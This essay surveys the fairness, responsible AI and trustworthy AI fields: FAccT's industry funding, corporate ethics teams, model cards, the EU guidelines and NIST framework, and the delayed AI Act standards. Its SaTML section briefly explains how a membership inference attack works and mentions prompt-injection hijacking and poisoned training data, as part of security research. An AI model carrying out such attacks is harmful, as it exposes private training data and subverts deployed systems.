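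In a well-known paper at the 2019 conference, Andrew Selbst and colleagues argued that mathematical tests of fairness might be inadequate because fairness depends on the whole setting in which people use a program. If judges follow a risk score for some defendants and overrule it for others, the result may be unfair even when the score passes every test.

The organisers had begun to respond before the 2022 study. *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020), an attendee's account, describes new tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, and sessions for criticising the field itself. Laufer and colleagues also found that legal, social and ethical work had grown between 2018 and 2021. In 2026, authors chose evaluation as the main area for 115 of the 325 accepted papers, people's experiences of systems for 78, power and practice for 40, and law and philosophy for 30 each.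 Measurement is still the largest subject, but it is no longer accurate to say that FAccT publishes little except fairness formulas.

Corporate money is a harder problem. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) bases much of its case on a 2021 paper that audited Pymetrics, whose software scores job applicants by how closely they resemble an employer's successful staff. Pymetrics paid for the audit and set its scope, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there, including the chief executive. The auditors found that the software met the four-fifths rule, and Pymetrics then advertised the software as "independently audited". Christo Wilson, the audit paper's lead author, was on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted it.

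The auditors had disclosed the payment and the limits on their work, and the arrangement gave them access to source code that outsiders would not normally see. Young and colleagues accept that the conclusion might have been the same without the money, but they doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed the audit. In medicine, reviewers who compared many trials found that company-funded research is more likely to favour the company's product. Young and colleagues had no such comparison for FAccT, so their evidence is one troubling case and a reasonable analogy with medicine.

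Their statement that the main sponsors were companies also needs some qualification. For 2019 they list five companies and six foundations, but not how much each paid. The description fits later years better. Of the nine supporters that ACM named in 2025, seven were companies (Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and TikTok), one was the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and one was a research centre.

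FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* defends taking this money because it lowers the cost of attending and pays for a hybrid conference. The rules have become stricter. In July 2022, a month after Young and colleagues presented their paper, the steering committee voted to make executive committee members declare their employers, funding and financial interests. The executive committee then commissioned *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* from two insiders, Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023). Under the current policy, the steering committee has to approve each sponsor, and sponsors pay into a general fund and cannot choose how the conference spends it. Such rules can stop a company from buying a particular session, but they do less to stop researchers from avoiding a topic because they hope to work for the company.

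FAccT's members do not agree about industry funding either. Opinions were mixed when Dudy and colleagues asked them, in the summer of 2025, to write short statements about the conference and vote on them online. 128 people took part. Only 3 percent agreed that FAccT should rely less on sponsors by ending its financial support for attendees, while 72 percent disagreed. The voters chose to take part and may not be typical of the membership.

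Young and colleagues' favourite example of activism at the conference is a fair for homemade magazines held next to it in Barcelona in 2020, where groups including the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition ran stalls. The example is awkward for their argument because Google's AI ethics team had rented the hall.

### American policy since 2025

The field lost much of its support from the US government in 2025. In March, Wired reported that NIST had deleted "AI fairness" from the work it expected of the AI Safety Institute's partners and had added reducing "ideological bias". In April, NSF began cancelling grants it connected with diversity or misinformation, and within about a month it had ended more than a thousand. Many of these were for science education, and the total does not separate out the grants that dealt with algorithms. The White House also asked Congress to cut NSF's 2026 budget by more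 than half, but in January 2026 Congress approved about $8.75 billion, slightly less than the year before.

A change in the law may have a longer effect than the cancelled grants. The four-fifths rule is part of the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal because of its effects on a group even if nobody meant to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and in December the Justice Department withdrew its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. An American company therefore has less reason to fear a federal investigation if its software fails the test. Workers can still sue under the employment statute, as applicants rejected by Workday's screening software have done. New York City still requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and European law creates further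 demand for fairness testing.

So far the conference shows no decline. Submissions rose by 12 percent in 2025 and 21 percent in 2026. These increases are weak evidence that the cuts did little harm, because a paper submitted in January 2026 may describe work funded two years earlier. FAccT is international, so growth in other countries could hide losses in the United States. Some reviewers also suspected that authors had used language models to write papers without disclosing it, and easier writing may account for part of the increase.

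Travel is a more visible difficulty. The 2026 chairs shortened their reviewing schedule partly to leave authors time to get visas. In Dudy and colleagues' poll, 71 percent of those who voted on the idea wanted local meetings for people who could not get a visa. FAccT has met outside the United States every year since 2024, but politics need not be the reason, since it had also met in Barcelona and Seoul before then.

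The field had little support in the party that now controlled research funding. Of the 54 people who described their politics to Laufer and colleagues, two-thirds chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". The study's sample of 60 volunteers was poor, but all five of its researchers said they leaned left too, and they considered the lack of political variety a weakness before the grant cancellations began.

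Private donors have offered some replacement money. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar, promised $500 million over five years for a joint programme called Humanity AI. The programme also covers education, labour, security and the arts, so fairness researchers can expect only part of the money.

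## Responsible AI: a corporate function and a research label

Many of the fairness researchers who took company jobs in the late 2010s joined teams with "responsible AI" in their names. These teams write their company's rules for AI and check products against them before release. Responsible AI had no founding workshop or manifesto. The phrase came from European research policy and from business, and governments and people who count papers later used it for their own purposes.

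### Where the phrase came from

Around 2011 officials at the European Commission began to promote "responsible research and innovation". They wanted researchers to discuss the likely effects of a technology with the public while the technology was still easy to change. In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published a widely used version, which asks researchers to anticipate consequences, examine their own assumptions, involve the public and change their plans in response. They had tried it on a British project about cooling the climate. Its engineers wanted to spray water from a hose hanging from a balloon a kilometre up, to test equipment that might one day release reflective particles. An outside panel made them answer questions about risks and public opinion first, and in 2012 the engineers cancelled the test, partly because of a dispute over a patent.

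The computer scientist Virginia Dignum brought similar ideas into AI research and published the book *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* in 2019. Companies were already using the phrase. The consulting firm Accenture appointed Rumman Chowdhury to lead its work on responsible AI in 2017, and Microsoft published six AI principles in January 2018. Google published its own that June, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey that found 84 sets of AI principles from companies, governments and others.

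The companies probably drew as much on the older language of corporate social responsibility as on ideas from the European Union. They also mostly left out the public, even though public objections were supposed to be able to stop a project.

### From principles to a release decision

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed recent description of the work, though the company has an interest in looking good. Its principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. An engineer asked to build a program that ranks patients on a hospital waiting list could not do much with these principles alone, so since 2019 an internal Responsible AI Standard has turned them into requirements.

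The engineers first answer a few factual questions about the product, and the answers determine which requirements apply. The waiting-list program also needs a "sensitive use" review, because it could affect people's access to healthcare. Products that could cause serious physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights, need the same review.

The team then carries out the impact assessment, working out who will use the program, whom it will affect and how it could go wrong. The team should check, for example, what the ranking predicts. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a program widely used in American healthcare predicted patients' future costs instead of how ill they were. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower priority. A team that finds such a problem can choose a different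 target, retrain the program and compare its errors across groups. For a chatbot, the team would also have people try to provoke harmful answers.

The team then documents what the program is for, how well it works and where it fails. Finally, reviewers decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable. They might delay the release or require a doctor to approve each ranking.

From July 2025 to June 2026 Microsoft carried out more than 450 sensitive-use reviews, almost a quarter of the 1,900 or so since 2019, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. The process is busy, but these counts do not measure how often a review changed anything.

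### Model cards

The field's most successful tool is the model card, a short form that accompanies a trained model. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, presented it at the 2019 FAT\* conference. A model card states who made the model and what it should and should not be used for, and describes the data and the tests. The most important part gives results separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups, such as older women, much as *Gender Shades* had done.

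One of the two examples in the paper was a program that scores online comments for toxicity. The card compared two versions. The earlier one often treated harmless sentences as toxic when they contained words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did better. A website choosing a moderation tool would want to know this.

Model cards spread because they took little effort to write and suited almost any model. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, displays each model's card as its front page. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much longer "system cards" with their major releases. Regulation has since given companies another reason to write them. Microsoft revised its templates to meet a California law on training data and a European code of practice, and it published 20 cards for applications and platforms in the first part of 2026.

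Model cards have spread, but developers often leave them incomplete. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that developers usually described the training but often left out limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. The largest developers have also become less open by one measure. Their average score on a transparency index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index's questions.

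### Microsoft, Google and Meta

Microsoft had several groups working on responsible AI. Its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the principles to products, had about 30 people in 2020, including engineers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, though most of the others moved to different jobs in the company, according to 80 Level's *Microsoft has reportedly laid off the entire ethical AI team*. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the remaining members during a cut of 10,000 employees. It kept the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Microsoft defended the layoffs by saying that its product teams now had their own people accountable for applying the principles, as quoted by Meyer (2023) in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*.

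This defence had some merit, because Microsoft expanded its responsible AI function while closing its best-known ethics team. In May 2023 Natasha Crampton, who runs the Office of Responsible AI, wrote that nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. By the end of the year the company counted more than 400. In 2026 it had a council of senior executives, led by its president and its chief technology officer, and "champions" within the product groups.

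Google first sought advice on AI ethics from an external council, which it set up in spring 2019 and closed ten days later after employees objected to one of the members (TechRadar, *Google dissolves AI ethics council*). In February 2021, two months after Gebru's departure, the company put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*).

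A separate Responsible Innovation team checked projects against Google's principles. It did more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the chatbot Bard, according to a Wired report that OODA Loop reprinted. Its founder, Jen Gennai, left the role in January 2024. Google then moved 90 percent of the team to trust and safety, the department that deals with abuse of its services, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. BTW Media put the team at about 30 people and mentioned no layoffs. That April, Google brought its model-building teams together in Google DeepMind, as it explained in *Building for our AI future*, and its responsible AI researchers moved there too. As far as outsiders can tell, the work was still divided between DeepMind and trust and safety in 2026. In February 2025, Google removed from its principles the promise not to build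 AI for weapons.

Meta went furthest in breaking up its central teams. In September 2022 it disbanded a responsible innovation team of about two dozen people, a year after a vice president had publicly praised it (Taylor, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, 2022). Its Responsible AI team, which dated from 2018 or 2019, lost some members to layoffs in early 2023. For the British AI summit in early November that year, Meta told the organisers, "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team" (Meta, *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*, 2023). Within three weeks it had split up the team, moving most members to generative AI products and some to AI infrastructure (Verdict, *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI*, 2023).

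In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its product risk reviews. In October the company cut jobs in its risk department. It does not appear to have rebuilt a central responsible AI team since.

All three companies moved people closer to the products. This can help, because a reviewer who joins a project at the start can influence the design. But the reviewer may then report to the person trying to meet the launch date.

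### What practitioners told interviewers

In late 2019, Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people who did practical work on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Their jobs ranged from engineering to marketing, and 21 of them were in the United States. Fourteen worked alone, and 11 were volunteers who did the work on top of their official jobs. Some of the volunteers had trouble getting credit for it in their performance reviews.

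Most of their organisations acted only when the press, regulators or lawyers gave them a reason. Some practitioners used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica found out. One circulated screenshots of a program's worst results. Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers had looked for bias in a model about to go into use. A few organisations had begun to review systems routinely, but even there the work usually depended on one determined person.

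More companies had official teams by the time of the second study, but having one did not solve the problem. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes 25 interviews, mostly with current or former members of such teams, though four were with people who did other work in machine learning. Colleagues were generally friendly, but ethics staff seldom had the authority to require a change, and product managers controlled the time and money. One woman avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told engineers she was there to help them make a better product.

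Metrics were another difficulty, because companies rewarded teams for revenue or user numbers and it was hard to prove that preventing a harm was worth losing a sale. When ethics staff offered engineers a tool for measuring fairness, the engineers wanted to know what score would count as a pass, and often there was no answer. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, also broke up the personal relationships the work depended on.

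Ali and colleagues call the result "decoupling", the sociological term for a gap between an organisation's formal policies and what it does or achieves. The burden then falls on individuals. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel launches, without the seniority or protection to do it safely.

Neither sample was random. Rakova and colleagues found participants through personal contacts, and three of the four researchers worked at Accenture or Spotify. Ali and colleagues, one of whom worked at Google, approached more than 150 people, many of whom refused, often because of confidentiality agreements. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, but those agreements may have kept the worst stories out. The two studies found very similar obstacles, so they are unlikely to describe only a few badly run companies.

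### Public money and the Pentagon

The phrase also appealed to research funders. In 2023 Britain's public research agency put £31 million into Responsible AI UK, a programme led from the University of Southampton. This was slightly more than the British institute's later fund for alignment. In 2024 the programme gave £12 million to three projects, on AI in policing and the courts, ways for non-experts to audit AI systems, and language models in medicine and law. A separate programme based in Edinburgh funds work in the arts and humanities.

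These grants illustrate what Rip and Voß described, since a lawyer, a doctor and a computer scientist can all apply under the same name without having read one another's work. The money may turn some of them into a lasting group, but it is too early to know whether they will keep the name when the grants end.

The US Defense Department adopted five principles in February 2020, requiring military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable means that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The department followed these with a responsible AI strategy in 2022. In January 2026 it redefined "responsible AI" in a new AI strategy, rejecting models with "ideological" tuning and asking for contracts that allow any lawful use. Because the term can describe both policies, engineers can learn little from it about what to build.

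### Counting responsible AI papers

Stanford HAI counted 1,521 responsible AI papers at six major conferences in 2025, up from 1,278 in 2024 and 329 in 2019. The conferences were AAAI, NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AIES and FAccT. At the first four, which cover AI in general, responsible AI papers made up about 8 percent of the total, roughly the same share as in 2019, so most of the increase seems to come from the conferences getting larger.

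Researchers did not necessarily think of these papers as responsible AI. According to the report's appendix, Stanford HAI searched for keywords and then had people or a language model check the results. The listed keywords include "security", "causality", "interpretability" and "differential privacy", a mathematical method for protecting personal data, but not "responsible AI". Someone who studies attacks on neural networks could be counted without ever having used the phrase. Security and safety was the largest category, with 641 papers, ahead of fairness and bias with 462.

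The method also leaves out papers that arguably belong. It classified 67.43 percent of the 218 papers FAccT accepted that year as responsible AI, or 147 papers. It excluded the other 71, although they had passed review at a conference devoted to the subject. The same calculation gives about 420 papers for NeurIPS. Most of the "responsible AI literature" in this count is therefore work from general machine-learning conferences that the index grouped under one heading.

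American papers fell from 788 to 394 in one year, while Chinese papers rose from 322 to 812. Stanford HAI considers this consistent with China's general lead in AI publishing. But a fall of exactly half could also reflect a change in how the index assigned papers to countries, so it would be unwise to base an argument on it.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics accuse companies of "ethics washing", which means inventing or exaggerating a concern for ethics to protect their reputation or avoid regulation. Meta's statement to the British summit is hard to defend against this charge. Companies in general do not have a much better record. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80 percent had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

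But some teams' work did lead companies to change or withdraw products, which they would not have needed to do if they wanted only good publicity. In 2021 Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, then led by Rumman Chowdhury, tested the program that cropped photographs in users' feeds. The team found small biases in favour of white people and women, and Twitter stopped cropping most photographs automatically. In 2022, as part of revising its Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw face-analysis tools that were supposed to detect emotions or guess a person's age and gender.

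Outsiders had complained first in both cases. Twitter's users had posted examples of the cropping problem, and scientists had long disputed that software could read emotions from faces. Neither change threatened its company's main source of income. The evidence fits the view that these teams can win when the fix is cheap or the criticism is already public, and usually lose when they would delay an important launch. Elon Musk dismissed nearly all of Twitter's team in November 2022, shortly after buying the company.

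Ali and colleagues also think the simple version of the charge is wrong, because it treats ethics staff as decoration when many of them get results through persuasion. This is fair to the staff but less of a defence of their employers, who could have given them the authority to require changes. Companies do have honest commercial reasons to want the work done, and Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) calls trustworthy AI "good for business", but problems arise when the work doesn't serve a company's commercial interests.

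### A profession in the making

Responsible AI looks more like a young profession than a research community. Its practitioners share tasks, such as impact assessments and release reviews, and can move between companies to do them. Since 2024 the main association of privacy professionals has offered an exam and a certificate in AI governance. But the methods come mostly from fairness, privacy and security research, and researchers who study this work publish in other fields' venues. Ali and colleagues presented their interviews at FAccT, and Rakova and colleagues published theirs in a journal series on human-computer interaction.

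Demand for the work has outlasted the famous teams. In a survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of organisations without any responsible AI policies fell from 24 percent in 2024 to 11 percent in 2025. Dedicated AI governance staff had the main responsibility in 17 percent of organisations, up from 14 percent. The report's summary instead gives this as 17 percent growth in such roles. Information security had the main responsibility in 21 percent of organisations, and risk and compliance in 19 percent. The survey relied on companies' self-reports and excluded China.

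Privacy work offers a precedent. Rakova and colleagues point out that companies first published privacy principles, then appointed specialists, then struggled to make the specialists effective. Law helped, partly because the rules were vague and companies had to rely on their own experts' judgment. Companies still name the European data protection law more often than any other influence on responsible AI, and 60 percent cited it in the 2025 survey. If AI governance follows the same course, most of its practitioners will work in compliance departments, with secure jobs and little reason to think of themselves as researchers.

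## Trustworthy AI: a field defined by governments and standards bodies

While companies were writing their own principles for responsible AI, the European Commission asked an expert group to write some that could apply to everyone. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. Research funders, legislators and standards committees then adopted the term, and trustworthy AI probably gained more official support than any other proposed field. The people working under that name have found it much harder to agree on a method.

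### The expert group and its list

The Commission appointed the 52 members in June 2018. Some came from companies such as Google, IBM, SAP and Bosch, and others from universities or from organisations for consumers, workers and digital rights. They included Virginia Dignum and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds AI safety research. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group. It published a draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

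Under the final guidelines, a trustworthy system is lawful, ethical and robust. The group turned this into seven requirements and added a list of self-assessment questions for developers. The Commission planned to try the list out in the summer of 2019 and revise it early in 2020 (European Audiovisual Observatory, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, 2019). The final version came out in July 2020. It asks a development team, for example, whether an attack or an unexpected situation could make the system dangerous, and whether the team has a fallback plan. A conscientious team could find the list useful, but because nobody checks the answers and no answer counts as a fail, a buyer learns little from hearing that a supplier has completed it.

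Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz and a member of the group, criticised the guidelines in a newspaper as soon as they appeared. He called them a compromise he was not proud of, though still the best text on the subject anywhere. *Ethics washing made in Europe* counts four ethicists among the 52 members and says that industry had too much influence. Metzinger and a colleague had drawn up "red lines", things that nobody should ever do with AI, such as building lethal autonomous weapons or scoring citizens on their behaviour. By his account, the chairman asked whether the group could drop the word "non-negotiable", and other members then insisted on removing "red lines" too. The group deleted some of the red lines and presented the rest as "critical concerns".

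Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had helped Metzinger with some of the drafting, was also disappointed, and none of their joint work reached the final text (Häggström, 2019). But at least one red line returned in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which bans several kinds of social scoring. The Act exempts military systems, so it does not cover autonomous weapons. Metzinger had warned that companies use ethical debates to delay regulation, but in this case regulation still followed five years later.

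The label also served an industrial purpose. In an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), Metzinger said that Europe had already lost to the United States and China in parts of the technology. "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" might be a selling point, he said, if people could not trust American and Chinese products on ethical grounds.

### NIST's version

An American law that took effect in January 2021 required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, including a common account of trustworthiness. NIST published it in January 2023. The framework also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, but they do not match the European ones.

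| European guidelines, 2019 | NIST framework, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | no separate item |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
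| Societal and environmental well-being | no separate item |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent |

NIST splits one European requirement into three. It treats the first, "valid and reliable", as the basis for all the other properties on its list, because a system that gives wrong answers is useless, however private or transparent it is. The framework discusses human oversight and effects on society elsewhere, but not as properties of a system. Engineers would probably prefer NIST's list because more of it can be measured. A government can also edit it more easily, and in July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

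Neither list ranks its items or settles what to do when they conflict. For example, a hospital that deletes patients' ethnicity from its records to protect their privacy will find it harder to check whether its software treats ethnic groups fairly.

### Grants with "trustworthy" in the title

Research money followed the policy quickly. Three of the larger programmes, with approximate sums:

| Programme | Money | Period | What came next |
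|---|---|---|---|
| TAILOR, a European network led from Linköping in Sweden | €12 million | 2020–2024 | Its coordinator was already leading a new project on language models |
| Confiance.ai, a French industrial programme | €45 million | 2021–2024 | Partners set up an association to look after the tools |
| TRAILS, an institute led from the University of Maryland | $20 million | 2023–2028 | Still running |

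TAILOR connected more than 50 universities, research institutes and companies. Its scientific aim was to combine machine learning with logical reasoning and optimisation, which many of its members had wanted to do before anyone called it trustworthy AI. The network paid for research visits and doctoral courses and wrote an online handbook. The handbook entry *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* credits the 2019 guidelines with having "set the stage" for the subject. When the grant ended, members could apply for other European money. In 2023 the coordinator, Fredrik Heintz, had already started TrustLLM, a project of about €7 million to build open language models for European languages.

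Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, used the phrase "trustworthy AI" in its calls for proposals. In one call from 2021, the phrase covered "verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency". People from unrelated specialities could apply under one name, as they could with Responsible AI UK. A later network, ENFIELD, promised AI that was trustworthy and green.

Confiance.ai was closer to AI safety engineering. Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales and other French companies worked with public laboratories on tools for checking data, testing models and monitoring them in use. They tried the tools on real products, including Renault software that inspects welds from photographs. After the programme ended, partners launched the European Trustworthy AI Association. It is the best sign of continuity among the three, because the companies had a reason to keep the tools working.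 But an association that maintains software needs far less money and fewer people than the original programme did.

The Maryland-based Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), which NSF and NIST fund together, studies how to involve the public in designing and governing AI. Many of its researchers do work that would fit at the FAccT conference. NSF had earlier used the word "trustworthy" for a $20 million institute at the University of Oklahoma, where meteorologists and computer scientists worked on forecasting hail and other severe weather. It is hard to think of a research problem that the two institutes share.

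Each of these programmes received more than the $7 million that the Future of Life Institute used to start a lot of alignment research in 2015. So a lack of early money cannot explain why trustworthy AI has no comparable community.

### SaTML

The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, or SaTML, is the best evidence that the name can attract a research community. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto and Patrick McDaniel of the University of Wisconsin–Madison organised the first conference in Raleigh, North Carolina, in February 2023. It has met every year since, in Toronto, Copenhagen and Munich.

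Most of its papers are about attacks and defences. In a membership inference attack, for instance, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular patient's record was used to train a hospital's model. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so the attacker compares the model's confidence on that record with that of similar models trained without it. Unusually high confidence suggests that the record was in the training data. Other papers deal with poisoned training data, stolen models, hidden instructions that hijack a chatbot, and differential privacy. Fewer are about fairness or interpretability. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the alignment researcher, co-wrote a 2023 survey of ways to look inside neural networks.

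A student at SaTML can learn what an attack is, try a stronger one, and show that somebody's defence fails. At the first conference, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued that real attackers rarely use the sophisticated mathematics in most papers, because simpler tricks work. Healthy fields have disputes like this, but the field here is the security of machine learning, which had its own problems and workshops well before 2019. The conference covers perhaps two or three of the Commission's seven requirements in any depth.

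### Robustness, from guideline to laboratory

Robustness should be one of the easier requirements to turn into a test. The 2019 guidelines combine it with safety and call for resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, and reproducible results.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a medical device, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 15 contains no metrics or thresholds. Article 15 also puts resistance to deliberate attacks under cybersecurity, whereas machine-learning researchers usually count it as a kind of robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to reconcile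 the legal terms with the research.

In European product law, legislators often set the goal and standards bodies write the details. If the European Commission approves a standard and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity". According to the Commission, this means the law automatically treats the product as compliant. The company may choose another method, but then it has to show that the method is good enough.

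In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the Act, listing accuracy and robustness as separate items. Their joint AI committee first combined the two in one draft, Part 2 of an "AI trustworthiness framework". StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* invited experts to help write the requirements. AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, singled out the draft in its guide to robustness, which gave non-binding interim advice to companies that could not wait for the standards.

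Then the committee rearranged the framework. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards office, Portail Qualité, lists Part 2 as transparency and does not include robustness among the main drafts. Robustness is now Part 5, a separate project with a start date of 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the German standards body DIN. The work on robustness in effect restarted more than three years after the Commission's request, though the committee can presumably reuse much of the old text. A different draft, on cybersecurity, covers deliberate attacks such as poisoned data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*.

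Laboratories know how to run tests. An international report, which Europe has adopted, sorts them into statistical tests, formal proofs, and experiments that rely on expert judgment. A further part in preparation, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, sets out how to use the statistical ones. But somebody still has to choose the test, and Tamponi and colleagues show how much this choice matters by comparing two medical studies that used the same general type of neural network to find disease in images. The first looked for kidney cancer in tissue samples, and its researchers altered the images with six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The second looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its researchers trained the program on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. A program that passed one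 of these tests could easily fail the other.

Suppose a laboratory repeats the second kind of test. The program finds 920 of 1,000 tuberculosis cases from the hospital where it was trained, and 870 of 1,000 from a hospital abroad. The drop is 5 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014,

so the laboratory can be 95 percent confident that the real drop is between about 2.3 and 7.7 points. It has measured robustness properly and still cannot tell the manufacturer whether the program passes. Article 15 gives no limit, no approved European standard supplies one, and the manufacturer could have picked a foreign hospital with more similar patients.

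Demanding one limit for every product would be unreasonable, since a 5-point drop might be acceptable in a program that gives a radiologist a second opinion and disastrous in one that sends patients home. A standard could instead tell companies how to derive a limit from how the product will be used, as engineers do in a safety case. Tamponi and colleagues want general standards to link to detailed ones for each domain, with a shared collection of tests that companies can add to. The Commission's research centre, the JRC, preferred a small number of general standards that are still clear and prescriptive, which is probably impossible for robustness.

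### The standards and the timetable in late 2026

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, April 2025, and then an extended one that August. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, found only one harmonised standard in place, EN 18286 on quality management. The standard took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

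EN 18286 specifies how a company should organise its work and procedures. A company that follows it must still decide for itself how much its X-ray program's performance may drop. Committees already had plenty of experience with management standards, which may be why this one was ready first.

Other drafts have got further than the one on robustness. The cybersecurity draft went out for public comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its target date (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*), and the logging draft followed three weeks later, more than 15 months late (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*). In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC had adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, under which a small group would finish the six most delayed drafts, with a target of the end of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

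People involved give different reasons for the delay. Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise, as trade unionists reported in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Leon Smith, who writes about the standards work, cites the need for consensus in an unusually large and varied committee, and requirements that no existing international standard covered. The Europeans had also added to their own work by declining to write the trustworthiness and risk standards jointly with the international bodies (ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024)). They declined because international standards on risk mostly deal with risks to the organisation, while the Act is about risks to people.

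In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists late standards and unprepared national authorities among its reasons. Rules for uses such as hiring and credit, due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, due in August 2027, will apply from 2 August 2028. Other parts of the Act, including the bans and the rules for general-purpose models, already apply. By October the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, so the companies behind the big chatbots rely on a code of practice, which does not give them a presumption of conformity.

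Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only given itself more time. Someone who wants strict rules could make the same complaint for the opposite reason. There is also a dispute about who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the EU's ombudsman, who on 27 November asked the Commission to seek more openness from the organisations that draft them (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

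### Can anyone trust a machine?

Metzinger also objected to the name. In a passage quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

Many philosophers would support him by distinguishing trust from reliance. Annette Baier made the distinction in 1986 with the story of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his daily walk. If Kant had overslept, he would have inconvenienced them but not betrayed them, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. On this view, trusting someone involves expecting them to care about you or honour a commitment, so people can rely on a braking system but not trust it. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, adds that if people talk about trusting the machine, they may stop asking about the company that built it, which,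 unlike the machine, a court can punish.

The expert group had partly anticipated this, since its guidelines apply trustworthiness to the people and processes around a system as well as to the technology. That is a sensible answer, but it makes the phrase "trustworthy AI" rather misleading. It also doesn't resolve Metzinger's worry, because an untrustworthy government could use robust, accurate software to mistreat people more efficiently.

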